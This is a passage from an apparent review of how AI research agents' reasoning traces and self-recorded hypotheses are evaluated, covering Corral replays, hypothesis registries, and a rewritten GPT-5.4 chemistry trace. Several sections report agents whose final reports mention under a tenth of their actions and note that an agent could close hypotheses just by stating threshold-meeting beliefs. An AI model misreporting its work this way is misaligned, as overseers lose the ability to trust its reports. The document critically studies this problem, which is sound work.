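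The problem is greatest for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in the study that always thinks before it answers. If it rejected a hypothesis while thinking and then wrote only its new plan in the ReAct thought, a graph of that thought would contain no revision. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS has the highest share of traces without an update (82%). GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and the description of the runs includes no thinking phase for Claude. The results therefore reveal little about the long raw traces of current reasoning models.

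### Replaying part of an earlier run

The researchers also tested what happens when an agent continues from part of an earlier run. They chose tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time and saved its successful and failed runs. They then inserted either the first one or two steps of a saved run, or all but the last one or two, into the history of a new run and let the agent continue. The inserted steps contained the earlier thoughts and tool calls, and software reran each call so that the results matched the new run. The agent attempted each task 15 times in each condition.

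In the procedural tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its performance above the baseline. In spectroscopy and the ion task, early steps barely helped and sometimes left the agent at or below the baseline. Performance in these tasks rose sharply only when the agent received nearly the whole run. The researchers conclude that scaffolds and good examples can correct poor performance in procedural work but not in hypothesis-driven reasoning.

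A simpler explanation is that early and late steps contain different information. At the start of an ion task, a sensible agent would probably list the reagents and possible ions without help, so the first steps of a good run add little. In a procedural task, by contrast, the first steps may already settle which data to load and which method to use. By the end of a successful ion run, the history contains the decisive test results and probably the correct interpretation, so the agent has little left to do but submit the answer. Even an agent that reasons well would therefore be expected to gain mostly from the later steps of an ion run.

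The experiment also can't show where the gain begins, because the researchers tried only the first two and last two steps, leaving most of a long run untested. An agent might have benefited from the first separating test, halfway through. Finding where the gain begins would help identify the step where the agents usually go wrong.

When agents in spectroscopy and the ion task received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less, although they had solved the same tasks at least 20% of the time from scratch. In the material-property tasks, the success rate stayed at 40% or above. The drops in spectroscopy and the ion task are evidence that agents recover poorly from a wrong line of reasoning, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether they write their revisions down. Part of the drop in the ion task could occur because the replayed tests use up sample that the agent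 would need for new ones, but that wouldn't explain the drop in spectroscopy.

The replay changes the thoughts, actions and results together, so it can't show whether the agent follows the earlier reasoning or just works with the data it inherits. Changing only the written reasoning could distinguish the two.

### The 41.4% of explained variance

According to the study's abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in performance and behaviour, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The 41.4% is the share attributed to reasoning ability, as measured by a separate multiple-choice test rather than from the traces.

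For each domain, experts wrote questions about facts and questions that require inference. One inference question describes a black salt that dissolves in acid to form a green solution, gives the result of a further test, and asks what else must be true. The researchers estimated each model's ability from its answers with the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability in the domain, $b$ the difficulty of the question, and $a$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They did this once for knowledge and once for reasoning. A second statistical model then predicted success on the agent tasks from the two abilities, the scaffold, the detail of the tool descriptions, the domain and level, and the individual task. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this model explained, and reasoning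 and knowledge together for 45.2%.

A model that answers inference questions well in a domain tends to complete tasks there. But the calculation doesn't use any pattern from the graphs, so it doesn't establish that failing to revise causes the poor scores, or that the patterns are properties of the base model. With only three models, any other difference between them that tracks their test scores, such as practice with tools, can also add to the share. The ion task shows that a model can answer many inference questions correctly and still complete few tasks. GPT-OSS answered 60% of the inference questions about ions correctly, compared with Claude's 70%, but solved far fewer of the tasks in either scaffold.

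The 1.5% for the scaffold needs similar care, because the statistical model estimates one scaffold effect for all three models, which hides a very large effect on GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS solved none of the catalyst-surface tasks in the ReAct format and all of them with structured tool calls. On the easiest synthesis tasks, its success rate rose from 5% to 78%. Claude did about equally well in both formats on these tasks. GPT-OSS produced malformed responses in 41% of traces, and the researchers didn't add repairs for this. Its graphs therefore come from the format in which it performed worse.

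The study tested only two simple scaffolds, so it gives limited support to the claim that better scaffolds can't fix the reasoning. The researchers place more elaborate designs outside its scope. LamaLab's documentation lists two other agents, one that plans hierarchically and one that evaluates its past actions and learns from errors. The second is meant to encourage the kind of revision that the traces lacked, but the study included neither in its comparison.

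### Later evidence on revision

*EvoSCM* (2026) cites the Corral result as evidence that refutation rarely changes an agent's hypotheses, but does not retest that finding. As a remedy, it proposes having the agent express its beliefs as causal models that software can run, so that a failed prediction counts against a specific mechanism.

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports more mixed results. The researchers gave five agents a partly misleading prior belief, and all five rejected the false part on the evidence. But one of them defended its choice of what to measure with physics that its own data contradicted. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 with other models, agents reached results that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. Agents can therefore revise a belief after contrary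 evidence and still explain their results badly. The sample is too small to estimate how often either happens.

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, an October 2026 preprint, tests belief revision in newer models more closely by comparing their updated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule requires. Without reasoning, models broke the rule. When the problem determined the correct probabilities, modern reasoning models calculated them exactly, and they remained consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With tools, they could also approximate probabilities too complex to calculate exactly.

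This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to revise beliefs, at least in newer models, but the ion task demands more. The agent isn't told how likely a white solid is under each hypothesis, and it has to choose the next test as well as interpret the last one. Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning improved interpretation much more than the choice of evidence. Science News reported that agents built on reasoning models had not yet been tested on the Corral tasks. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, but its trouble with the ReAct format makes it a poor test case. A fairer trial would give a current reasoning model a format it handles reliably and score whether each reagent it adds distinguishes between the ions that are still possible.

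## Agents that record their own hypotheses and confidence

The Corral graphs rely on a judge model to find hypotheses and revisions in free text after a run ends. Developers can instead make the agent fill in fixed fields while it works, so a reader can look up a hypothesis or confidence level without inferring it. This removes the judge's reading errors, but the agent still writes many of the entries itself.

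### Nine fields at every step

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) released 558 runs in this format. The tasks cover drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature, and range from looking up the molecular weight of aspirin to proposing a new solid electrolyte for batteries. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 124 tasks. Four small open-weight models attempted 30 each, almost always in a single response without tools.

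Each step has a number, a timestamp, a phase of work (such as hypothesis or analysis), the model's thought, its action, the resulting observation, any error, what triggered any revision, and the model's confidence from 0 to 1. The confidence field can be left empty, and Bansal and Balaji report no analysis of it. The runs are also short. Half of those from the three large models have two steps or fewer, which leaves little room to test a hypothesis and revise it.

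A judge model could score 363 of the 372 runs from the large models. The error counts below cover all 372.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs judged successful | 88.6% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| Tool calls | 301 | 465 | 350 |
| Tool-misuse errors | 10 | 46 | 308 |
| Reasoning errors | 51 | 119 | 153 |

The success rates don't differ significantly, but the types of error do. Tool misuse makes up 66.7% of Claude's errors, while reasoning errors make up 83.6% of GPT-5.4's. Bansal and Balaji conclude that Claude needs better training with tools and GPT-5.4 needs better reasoning. The counts don't support their conclusion about GPT-5.4. It has the highest share of reasoning errors only because it made so few tool errors, and Claude made three times as many reasoning errors.

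It is also doubtful that these are reasoning errors. Software counts one whenever the text contains a phrase such as "mistake" or "let me correct", and it uses the same phrases to count revisions. At 0.87 revisions per run, the 372 runs contain about 324 revisions, almost the same as the 323 reasoning errors. The error count therefore includes slips that a model notices and corrects but omits those it never notices. Keyword searches also miss revisions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Last Step Matters* to find changes of direction in web-research agents, and it caught 76% of those that human readers had marked.

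The tool-error counts are more reliable, because the software logs an exception or a timeout regardless of what the model writes. But Claude has nearly as many tool errors as tool calls, which may reflect a mismatch between Claude and this scaffold. Claude still succeeded in 84% of its judged runs, so it probably answered many of the tasks from memory.

In 68.1% of the 116 runs with at least one error, the first error came at the first step. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures, but they acknowledge that their scaffold may cause part of the pattern, since the first real action is usually a tool call. Errors also hardly predict failure in this dataset. The researchers trained five classifiers on eight features of each run, including its errors and revisions, and none predicted success better than always guessing the more common outcome.

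Language models judge the runs, and no human has yet checked their ratings. Bansal and Balaji had two models rate 60 runs and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.82 for how autonomously the agent had worked but only 0.63 for correctness, the rating that matters most for the success rates. Three human experts are due to annotate 120 runs, and Bansal and Balaji want an alpha of at least 0.67 from them. Only the easy tasks have reference answers, so a run that proposes a new electrolyte or drug hypothesis currently counts as a success if a language model approves of its answer.

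### A registry of hypotheses

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, by Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo, describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires much more from the agent. The agent works as usual but manages its hypotheses through seven tools connected to a registry. The registry stores each hypothesis with its history, and new events can be added but old ones can't be changed.

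One of the test questions concerns double perovskites, crystals in which two kinds of metal atom can alternate in three dimensions, form layers or columns, or mix randomly. The agent had to find out which arrangement a machine-learned model of atomic forces prefers for each compound, and explain the pattern. Here is the record of one hypothesis, which the registry labels 4987:

| Step | What the agent must record | Hypothesis 4987 |
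|---|---|---|
| Propose | A statement, an observable it predicts, a prior belief and the reason for that belief | The arrangement depends on whether the metals' electronic states are compatible. Belief: 0.50 |
| Test | The kind of evidence, its direction, a check of the result, a new belief and the reason for it | The evidence goes against the hypothesis. Belief: 0.14 |
| Judge | A verdict of supported or refuted, or a reason for shelving the hypothesis | Refuted |
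| Revise | A new hypothesis with a link to its parent | The arrangement depends on how the metals complement each other in redox behaviour and bonding. Belief: 0.58 |

The agent later refuted the new hypothesis too, with a belief of 0.18. The two refutations redirected its search towards the explanation it finally adopted.

The software lets the agent change a belief only after attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the setup was adequate and the result valid. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a belief of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can't refine or merge hypotheses that it has neither tested nor judged.

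The agent chooses the number for each belief. Moving from 0.50 to 0.14 changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1:6, so by Bayes' rule the evidence should have been about six times as likely if hypothesis 4987 was false as if it was true. The protocol doesn't require the agent to report that ratio, so a reader can't check whether the belief fell by the right amount. If the agent had to state before each test how likely each result was under the rival hypotheses, software could calculate the new belief and compare it with the one the agent reported.

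### What the evaluation measured

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with a planning agent on a question about the crystal structures of dioxides. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, with three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. Under the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time.

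Much of this difference comes from the setup. Under the protocol, a belief update is a tool call that changes a number in the registry. The planning agent had no such tool, so a language model had to look for updates in its free text. The two agents also had different prompts and stopping rules. The comparison shows that GPT-5.5 will record its beliefs when given a place to do so, but it doesn't measure whether the protocol improved the answers.

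The agent generated 10 to 20 hypotheses for each of three research questions and settled all of them. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the prior beliefs of supported and refuted hypotheses overlapped while the final beliefs separated cleanly, and infer that the agent's interpretation of the evidence determined the verdicts. The overlap in the priors gives this inference some support, but the clean separation doesn't, because the registry rejects a "supported" verdict with a final belief below 0.8 and a "refuted" verdict with one above 0.2. The agent could close a hypothesis simply by stating a number that met the threshold.

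Every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent either gave high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them or didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. If the agent's priors were well calibrated, about one in five hypotheses with a prior of 0.8 would be false. A long run of supported hypotheses would therefore suggest weak tests or priors that were too low, but Takahara and Mizoguchi don't say how many hypotheses had priors above 0.7.

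The quality of the record also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis in its three dioxide runs, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, so the registry lists all three as untested even though the tool-call log records the computations.

### A graph built from the agent's reports

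*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a research agent's completed work instead of its beliefs. After each subtask, such as cleaning a dataset or training a classifier, the agent sends a short report to a second language model, the monitor. The monitor turns the report into a node with a title, a description, and links to any output files and the earlier steps it depends on. Software checks the format and adds the node to a graph that the user can watch as it grows.

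Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used the system to reproduce parts of published studies in seven cases. They judged 101 of the graphs' 103 nodes and 120 of their 125 links correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the graphs an average of 4.43 for interpretability and 4.29 for usability, compared with 2.51 for the usability of raw dialogue, logs and code. The 2.51 may contain an error, because one of the baseline scores is 0.8, which is below the bottom of the scale. The largest of the seven graphs scored only 2 for both interpretability and usability.

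These ratings support the claim that a graph is easier to follow than a log, but Gao and colleagues didn't test whether experts with the graph found more of the agent's mistakes. The 98% node accuracy is the share of recorded nodes that were right, so it doesn't count work that the agent left out. The monitor also sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made two independent experiments look like consecutive steps. A reader interested in strategy could conclude that the second experiment was a response to the first.

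The instructions also tell the agent not to send reports about planning, debugging or exploratory work. This keeps the graph readable, but it leaves out much of the evidence of how the agent chose its next step.

### Facts about the run and statements by the model

Suppose an agent's record shows that it computed a crystal's energy, marked the resulting value as evidence against a hypothesis, and lowered its confidence in that hypothesis to 0.14. If the scaffold logged the computation and the value, those are facts about the run. The marking and the new confidence level are the model's own statements. Storing them in a tamper-proof registry guarantees that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were accurate when the model wrote them.

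The name of a field in a trace doesn't always show what kind of evidence the field holds. In OpenDiscoveryTrace, the main runs of the large models used simulated web search, which drew its results from a model's own knowledge. The 128 searches therefore returned more model-written text, labelled "observation". A node in Graph of Trace looks like a logged event but begins as the agent's report. The attached files are better evidence because a reader can open them.

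Agents can omit most of their actions from their final reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared final reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Recording every step would reduce such omissions but wouldn't make the agents' stated reasons more accurate.

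Confidence is the easiest of the model's statements to check, because we can compare it with the outcome. Li and colleagues asked agents for a confidence score at every tool call in web-research tasks. At the halfway point, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs went on to succeed. Successful runs had higher scores than failed ones in about 60% of comparisons at that stage (chance would be 50%). By the end, this had risen to about 85%. They attribute the weak early signal partly to agents changing direction, since confidence in a line of search predicts little about the outcome once the agent has dropped it. Halfway scores were more informative in command-line tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones, as they often do in a laboratory.

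Training can improve these scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched its eventual results, and the agent's early scores became a usable warning of failure. The gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. A trained confidence field might therefore show how hard a problem is for the agent but not whether its current experiment is going well.

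### When a field changes the reasoning

Requiring an agent to record its beliefs can also change how it reasons. The evidence tool in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol makes the agent state its updated belief every time it attaches a result, even when it would otherwise have gone straight to the next computation. The agent may then revise a hypothesis it would have left alone, or record a revision that has no effect on what it does next. The first may be good for the research, but neither shows how the agent reasons when it doesn't have to record its beliefs.

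*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that asking models for a confidence score with each answer changed how well they resisted persuasion, and the effect varied greatly between models. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability in a separate conversation, which keeps the question from affecting the choice, but the stated probability then comes from a different run of the model.

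### Testing fields against free text

None of these projects shows that structured records are more accurate than free text. Li and colleagues made the closest comparison, collecting confidence from one model in three ways: alongside the tool call, in tags after the written reasoning, and through a separate call. With all three, confidence was a weak predictor early and a much better one at the end, so the format made little difference to the general pattern. But the model had to give a number each time, so the comparison didn't cover ordinary traces, in which the model isn't required to report its doubts.

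A proper test would run the same model on the same tasks with the same tools, randomly assigning each run to write either free text or structured records. A third group would fill in an equally long form that doesn't ask about hypotheses or beliefs, because extra writing alone might change the results. If the groups chose different experiments, the form would have changed the agent's behaviour, and a more accurate record would describe a different process from the one the agent follows when writing free text.

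The researchers would also need a standard that doesn't come from the model's text, such as a software check of the agent's choices in Corral's ion task. A recorded revision would count as accurate if the agent's later choices followed the new hypothesis. The researchers would have to count missing revisions as well as false ones, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by recording only the obvious revisions.

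The scoring has to treat free text and structured records equally. A judge model may misread free text but can copy a belief of 0.14 from a field without error, so structured records could look more accurate just because they are easier to read. Researchers could rewrite the fields as ordinary prose before the judge model processes them, and have people check a sample from each group for statements the model missed.

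An agent's later choices might match its recorded beliefs without depending on them. To check this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a researcher could change a stored belief from 0.14 to 0.80 partway through a run, leave the evidence unchanged, and see whether the agent chooses a different next test. If it doesn't, the agent probably isn't relying on the stored number to choose its tests.

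## A chemistry discovery told through a rewritten trace

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced that GPT-5.4 had helped improve a reaction used in drug research. They also released a summary of the reasoning trace behind the idea, though not the raw text, so outsiders can compare the model's planning with the experiments that followed. The summary ends before the first laboratory result.

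### The reaction and the result

Chan–Lam coupling attaches a carbon-based ring to another atom, in this case nitrogen. The ring comes from a boronic acid, where it is attached to a boron group that copper can replace. The copper joins the ring to the nitrogen and ends up in a spent form. An oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, has to restore the copper before it can work again.

The project used primary sulfonamides as the nitrogen source. Sulfonamide groups occur in many medicines, but their nitrogen reacts weakly, and much of the boronic acid turns into by-products before it can react with the nitrogen. TEMPO is a stable, mild oxidant that chemists often combine with copper to oxidise alcohols.

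According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), Molecule.one's automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The best conditions with TEMPO gave a mean yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without an added oxidant. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues tested only eight boronic acids and twelve sulfonamides per round (*TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*), so these percentages represent seven of eight and ten of twelve. Of the 96 pairs of boronic acids and sulfonamides, the number with a yield above 30% rose from 15 to 36.

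The yields are estimates, and the paper's supporting information omits the estimation method as confidential, so the bench-scale checks matter more. Chemists repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs, using more than 500 times as much material. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. The chemists had chosen four of the pairs because those pairs did well with TEMPO in the first round. The other ten are a fairer test because nine of them used boronic acids that neither round had included. TEMPO helped in eight of the ten. The exact amount of TEMPO used for those ten is uncertain, because the paper lists twice as much as the supporting information does.

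### From green solvents to sulfonamides

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* has three phases, and chemists intervened between them. The chemists first gave GPT-5.4 broad directions, such as making Chan–Lam coupling work for more substrates, so humans chose the reaction and the model looked for a way to improve it.

Phase 1 begins with a search for greener conditions: less copper, air as the oxidant, and a solvent that doesn't evaporate easily. The first candidate is a deep eutectic solvent, a liquid made by mixing two solids. A published example needed a lot of copper, a strong base and careful drying, so the focus shifts to the reaction's mechanism. Boric acid forms during the reaction, and calculations suggested it might help the copper work. Sulfonamides are set aside at this point because their products would be hard to identify.

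The trace soon returns to sulfonamides, which looked more open because chemists already had base-free methods for ordinary amines and little was left to discover there. *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* (Gandhi, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which the trace cites, reports 3,904 reactions with primary sulfonamides and found only 19 examples in earlier work. A primary sulfonamide can take up one ring or two, which is now an advantage because an instrument can tell the two products apart by mass.

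This reversal comes before the first steering prompt, which supports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.4 identified the sulfonamides independently. But phase 1 ends with a plan to test boric acid and fluoride with air as the only oxidant. It doesn't mention TEMPO.

### TEMPO enters, disappears and returns

After phase 1, chemists looked at the highest-ranked proposals and told the model to keep the substrates and explore different reaction conditions. The trace then covers nine plans, the first of which includes added oxidants. The chemists' instruction therefore probably led the model toward TEMPO, although OpenAI's summary of the instruction doesn't mention oxidants.

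That first plan includes TEMPO in one of its ten conditions, as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". TEMPO can help restore copper, but it can also trap radicals (highly reactive molecules with an unpaired electron). If it slowed the reaction, that would suggest radicals were involved, so testing it could help explain the mechanism even if it lowered the yield.

Three of the nine plans include TEMPO, but the final plan, which the chemists pursued, lists six other oxidants instead. Its main prediction is that two mild ones, NMO and benzoquinone, will rescue reactions that stall when there is very little copper.

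The chemists then asked the model to keep the structure of this plan and polish the details. The first draft in phase 3 has the same six oxidants. The next draft drops hydrogen peroxide, which can give off gas and react with the solvent, and Oxone, which adds a lot of salt without much new information. It replaces them with TEMPO and another peroxide. This is how TEMPO entered the final proposal, where its purpose was still partly diagnostic.

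### What the laboratory ran

Maria, Molecule.one's AI system, turned the proposal into laboratory instructions, and humans made what OpenAI calls slight corrections. The experiments still differed a good deal from the plan.

| | Last plan in the trace | First laboratory round |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate pairs | 500 | 96 |
| Sets of conditions | 10 | 53 |
| Copper per 100 sulfonamide molecules | 1 or 2 (20 in two controls) | 10, 20 or 40 |
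| TEMPO per 100 sulfonamide molecules | 20, as set in an earlier draft | 100 |
| Solvent | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme |
| Hydrogen peroxide and Oxone | Excluded | Included |

The largest human correction was to avoid DMSO, which chemists worried would react with the stronger oxidants. OpenAI doesn't say whether Maria or the chemists raised the dose of TEMPO. The increase may have mattered a great deal, because yields in the second round generally rose with the dose, up to 200 TEMPO molecules per 100 of sulfonamide. A laboratory that followed the trace exactly would probably have seen a smaller effect and might not have pursued it.

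The results went against the trace's main prediction. Rzymkowski and colleagues found that benzoquinone substantially lowered the yield and that NMO made little difference. TEMPO raised the mean yield in the first round from 12.2% to 19.6%. It also reduced oxidation of the boronic acid, which most of the strong oxidants increased.

When TEMPO returns in phase 3, the text gives two ways to interpret its effect. A higher yield would suggest that it helps air restore the copper, and a lower yield with fewer by-products would suggest that it traps radicals or blocks the catalyst. The laboratory got a higher yield with fewer by-products. Rzymkowski and colleagues now suspect that TEMPO protects the boronic acid, but they haven't established how it works. Neither round tested the low-copper hypothesis at the level specified in the trace. The lowest amount tested was 2.5 copper atoms per 100 sulfonamide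 molecules, and the best conditions used 20.

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 suggested mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction. That fits the general hypothesis but makes TEMPO more prominent than it is in the trace, where the model favours NMO and benzoquinone. TEMPO was one of the candidates the model listed, and it stood out when the reactions were measured.

GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the data and proposed the second round, which included a cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, that worked almost as well. The released text contains none of this reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the model revised its beliefs sensibly when the results came in. The optimisation and Corral studies found the most problems with this kind of revision.

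### A rewritten trace as a historical record

OpenAI calls the released text a rewritten summary but doesn't explain who or what rewrote it, how long the original was, or how the rewriter decided what to keep. The rewriter may have known that TEMPO worked, and so could have kept every passing mention of it while cutting similar mentions of additives that didn't work out. That would make TEMPO seem more important in the original reasoning than it was.

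Some details probably reflect the original plans, because they are hard to explain as hindsight. The plan that ended phase 2 leaves out TEMPO, and the trace includes a confident prediction about benzoquinone that turned out to be wrong. A rewriter who wanted a neat story would probably have changed both.

Another detail raises doubts about whether the trace is continuous. When TEMPO returns in phase 3, it "remains deliberately ambiguous", even though the two preceding plans don't include it. Perhaps GPT-5.4 could still see the earlier drafts, or perhaps the rewriter joined passages from separate runs and smoothed over the gap.

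The trace is therefore fairly good evidence of which ideas the plans contained, but weaker evidence of how one idea led to the next. A count of the doubts or changes of direction in it would mean little, as with any trace summary.

Stan Jastrzębski's *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* is the most detailed public reading of the trace. He discloses that he led the project for Molecule.one. He praises the model, though he also calls some of its chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic. But three of his claims about how the discovery happened need more evidence than the trace provides.

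### Whether the idea came from neighbouring chemistry

Jastrzębski writes that the novelty came from "cross-pollination". In his view, the model seems to have connected TEMPO's use in related oxidation reactions with its role as a probe for radicals in Chan–Lam coupling.

The trace includes references to reactions that combine copper with TEMPO and to an electrochemical study in which another additive restored copper faster than air does. But TEMPO already appears in the first plan of phase 2, before any discussion of work on it. The idea of using TEMPO may have come before the model found the supporting literature.

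The trace also includes an older Chan–Lam reaction that used TEMPO, a direct precedent rather than a neighbouring one. Rzymkowski and colleagues note that Patrick Lam, one of the chemists the reaction is named after, tested TEMPO in his early work and found that it only occasionally worked better than oxygen. They identified only two later studies that deliberately used it to develop a method. The new contribution is a broad test of TEMPO and the finding that it helps with sulfonamides. GPT-5.4 could have arrived at the idea by recalling an old, neglected additive, without borrowing from another field.

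Researchers could test the claim by giving GPT-5.4 the same prompts many times and varying which papers its search tool can find. If TEMPO appeared much less often when the papers on related oxidations were missing, that would support the cross-pollination account. If it appeared just as often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned about those reactions in training.

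### Whether the ideas developed in a non-linear way

The text moves from solvents to boric acid to sulfonamides, then through ligands, copper salts, oxidants and bases, and returns to earlier topics several times. Jastrzębski compares this with the way scientists work.

The chemists caused one of the biggest changes of direction when they told the model to stop changing the substrates. The nine plans in phase 2 may also have come from separate attempts. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and OpenAI describes what the chemists reviewed as "generated samples". If a rewriter put several samples in a row, they would look like a single line of reasoning that kept switching plans.

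The text also skips some ideas because another plan already covers them, as one would expect if the model had to produce a varied set of proposals. In that case, moving on to copper salts would not mean that the model had given up on ligands.

The return to sulfonamides in phase 1 is better evidence. The text gives reasons for rejecting them and for taking them up again, with no human prompt in between. The raw logs would show whether both passages came from the same run. With logs from many runs, a researcher could count how often the model returns without human prompting to an idea it had rejected.

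### Whether fewer experiments would have missed TEMPO

Jastrzębski also argues that the large number of experiments made the discovery possible. He thinks that with fewer experiments, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and never found its effect.

The trace supports part of this. Two successive plans with ten conditions each left out TEMPO, so a plan with only five might well have left it out too.

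The trace includes only ten conditions, but with each tested on 500 pairs of substrates, the total is 5,000 reactions. A chemist could test the same ten conditions, including TEMPO, on ten pairs with only 100 reactions. The other 4,900 would help show how general an effect is.

The first round gives a rough idea of how many pairs the laboratory needed. At the same copper loading, 26.6% of reactions with TEMPO passed the 30% yield mark, compared with 9.9% without an oxidant. If the laboratory had tried only ten random pairs under each condition, with independent results, TEMPO would have had more successes than the control about 76% of the time and tied with it about 15% of the time. This calculation favours the small screen because it uses the best of the six TEMPO conditions. A lead of one or two successes wouldn't have convinced anyone, but it could have justified further testing, so a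 screen a tenth of the size had a reasonable chance of finding TEMPO.

Molecule.one could check this without running another reaction, by drawing small random subsets from its data and counting how often TEMPO ranks first. Outsiders would need the raw reaction data, which the company has no current plan to release, its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. To test the part of the claim about the model, researchers would need to ask GPT-5.4 for plans with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reactions, many times each, and count how many include TEMPO.

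A later project suggests that the variety of experiments matters as well as their number. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a collaboration that connected Gemini 4 Argon to the same Maria platform. Nearly all of the first 384 experiments contained the same two incompatible ingredients and failed to produce the intended reaction. One experiment without the problematic ingredient worked. The team replaced that ingredient and adjusted other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded.

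### One released trace from four tested proposals

Human chemists chose four of GPT-5.4's proposals to test in the laboratory. According to OpenAI, the experiments disproved one and confirmed the other three, including the TEMPO proposal, though analysis of the rest continues. Only the TEMPO proposal has a published trace.

One success shows that such a system can contribute to a useful finding, but not which habits of reasoning helped. The traces of the disproved proposal and of the thousands that nobody tested might contain just as many borrowed ideas, changes of direction and doubtful probes. If those features are equally common in the failures, they don't explain the success. Releasing all four traces would allow a first comparison, but a real estimate would need many more, including traces of proposals chosen at random rather than by the model's ranking and the chemists' judgement.

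OpenAI reports that four experts reviewed the paper and supported its novelty, and it quotes Tim Cernak of the University of Michigan, who praised the mild conditions and the range of substrates. The paper thanks Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam for their feedback. Doyle and Lam both know the problem well, since Doyle is the last author of the sulfonamide study by Gandhi and colleagues and Lam had tried TEMPO himself. But the outside chemists commented on the chemistry, and their involvement doesn't validate the account of how GPT-5.4 reached the idea. OpenAI lists replication by independent laboratories as work still to do.

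Comparable laboratory projects offer little to compare with this trace. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The article, like the coverage of the Gemini project, focuses on designs and results rather than reasoning text. LamaLab published its agents' traces, but those come from tasks with known answers.

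Future projects could produce better evidence with little extra work. A company could deposit the raw traces of every proposal with an outside party before the laboratory starts, and release them when the results are in. Readers would then know that hindsight had not shaped the traces, and could compare the failures with the successes.

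## Counting reasoning moves in a model trained for chemistry

Unlike a single trace, counts over many traces might show which reasoning habits go with success, especially if the counts are taken throughout a model's training. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) counted four moves in traces from ether0, an open-weight model from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach (backtracking), naming an intermediate target (subgoal setting), and working back from the desired result to what it requires (backward chaining). The moves became more frequent in the tasks where reasoning helped most.

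ether0 answers one question at a time and runs no experiments, so strategy here means how it proceeds within a single answer. Each answer is a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text (ethanol is CCO). The tasks include proposing a molecule with a given formula and predicting the product of a reaction, and software can check every answer. The preprint describes 640,730 training problems, while the version that Narayanan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gives 577,790.

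### What the training rewarded

FutureHouse started from Mistral-Small-24B, an ordinary language model, and trained it to imitate 14,021 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model card, *ether0*, describes these traces as mostly incorrect, but FutureHouse used them to teach the model to reason in the right format. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialists, each on one task or a few related ones. They collected the specialists' correct responses, trained Mistral to imitate them, and trained the resulting model on all the tasks together.

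During reinforcement learning, a response normally earns 1 if its answer is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then compares each reward $r_i$ with those of the model's other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

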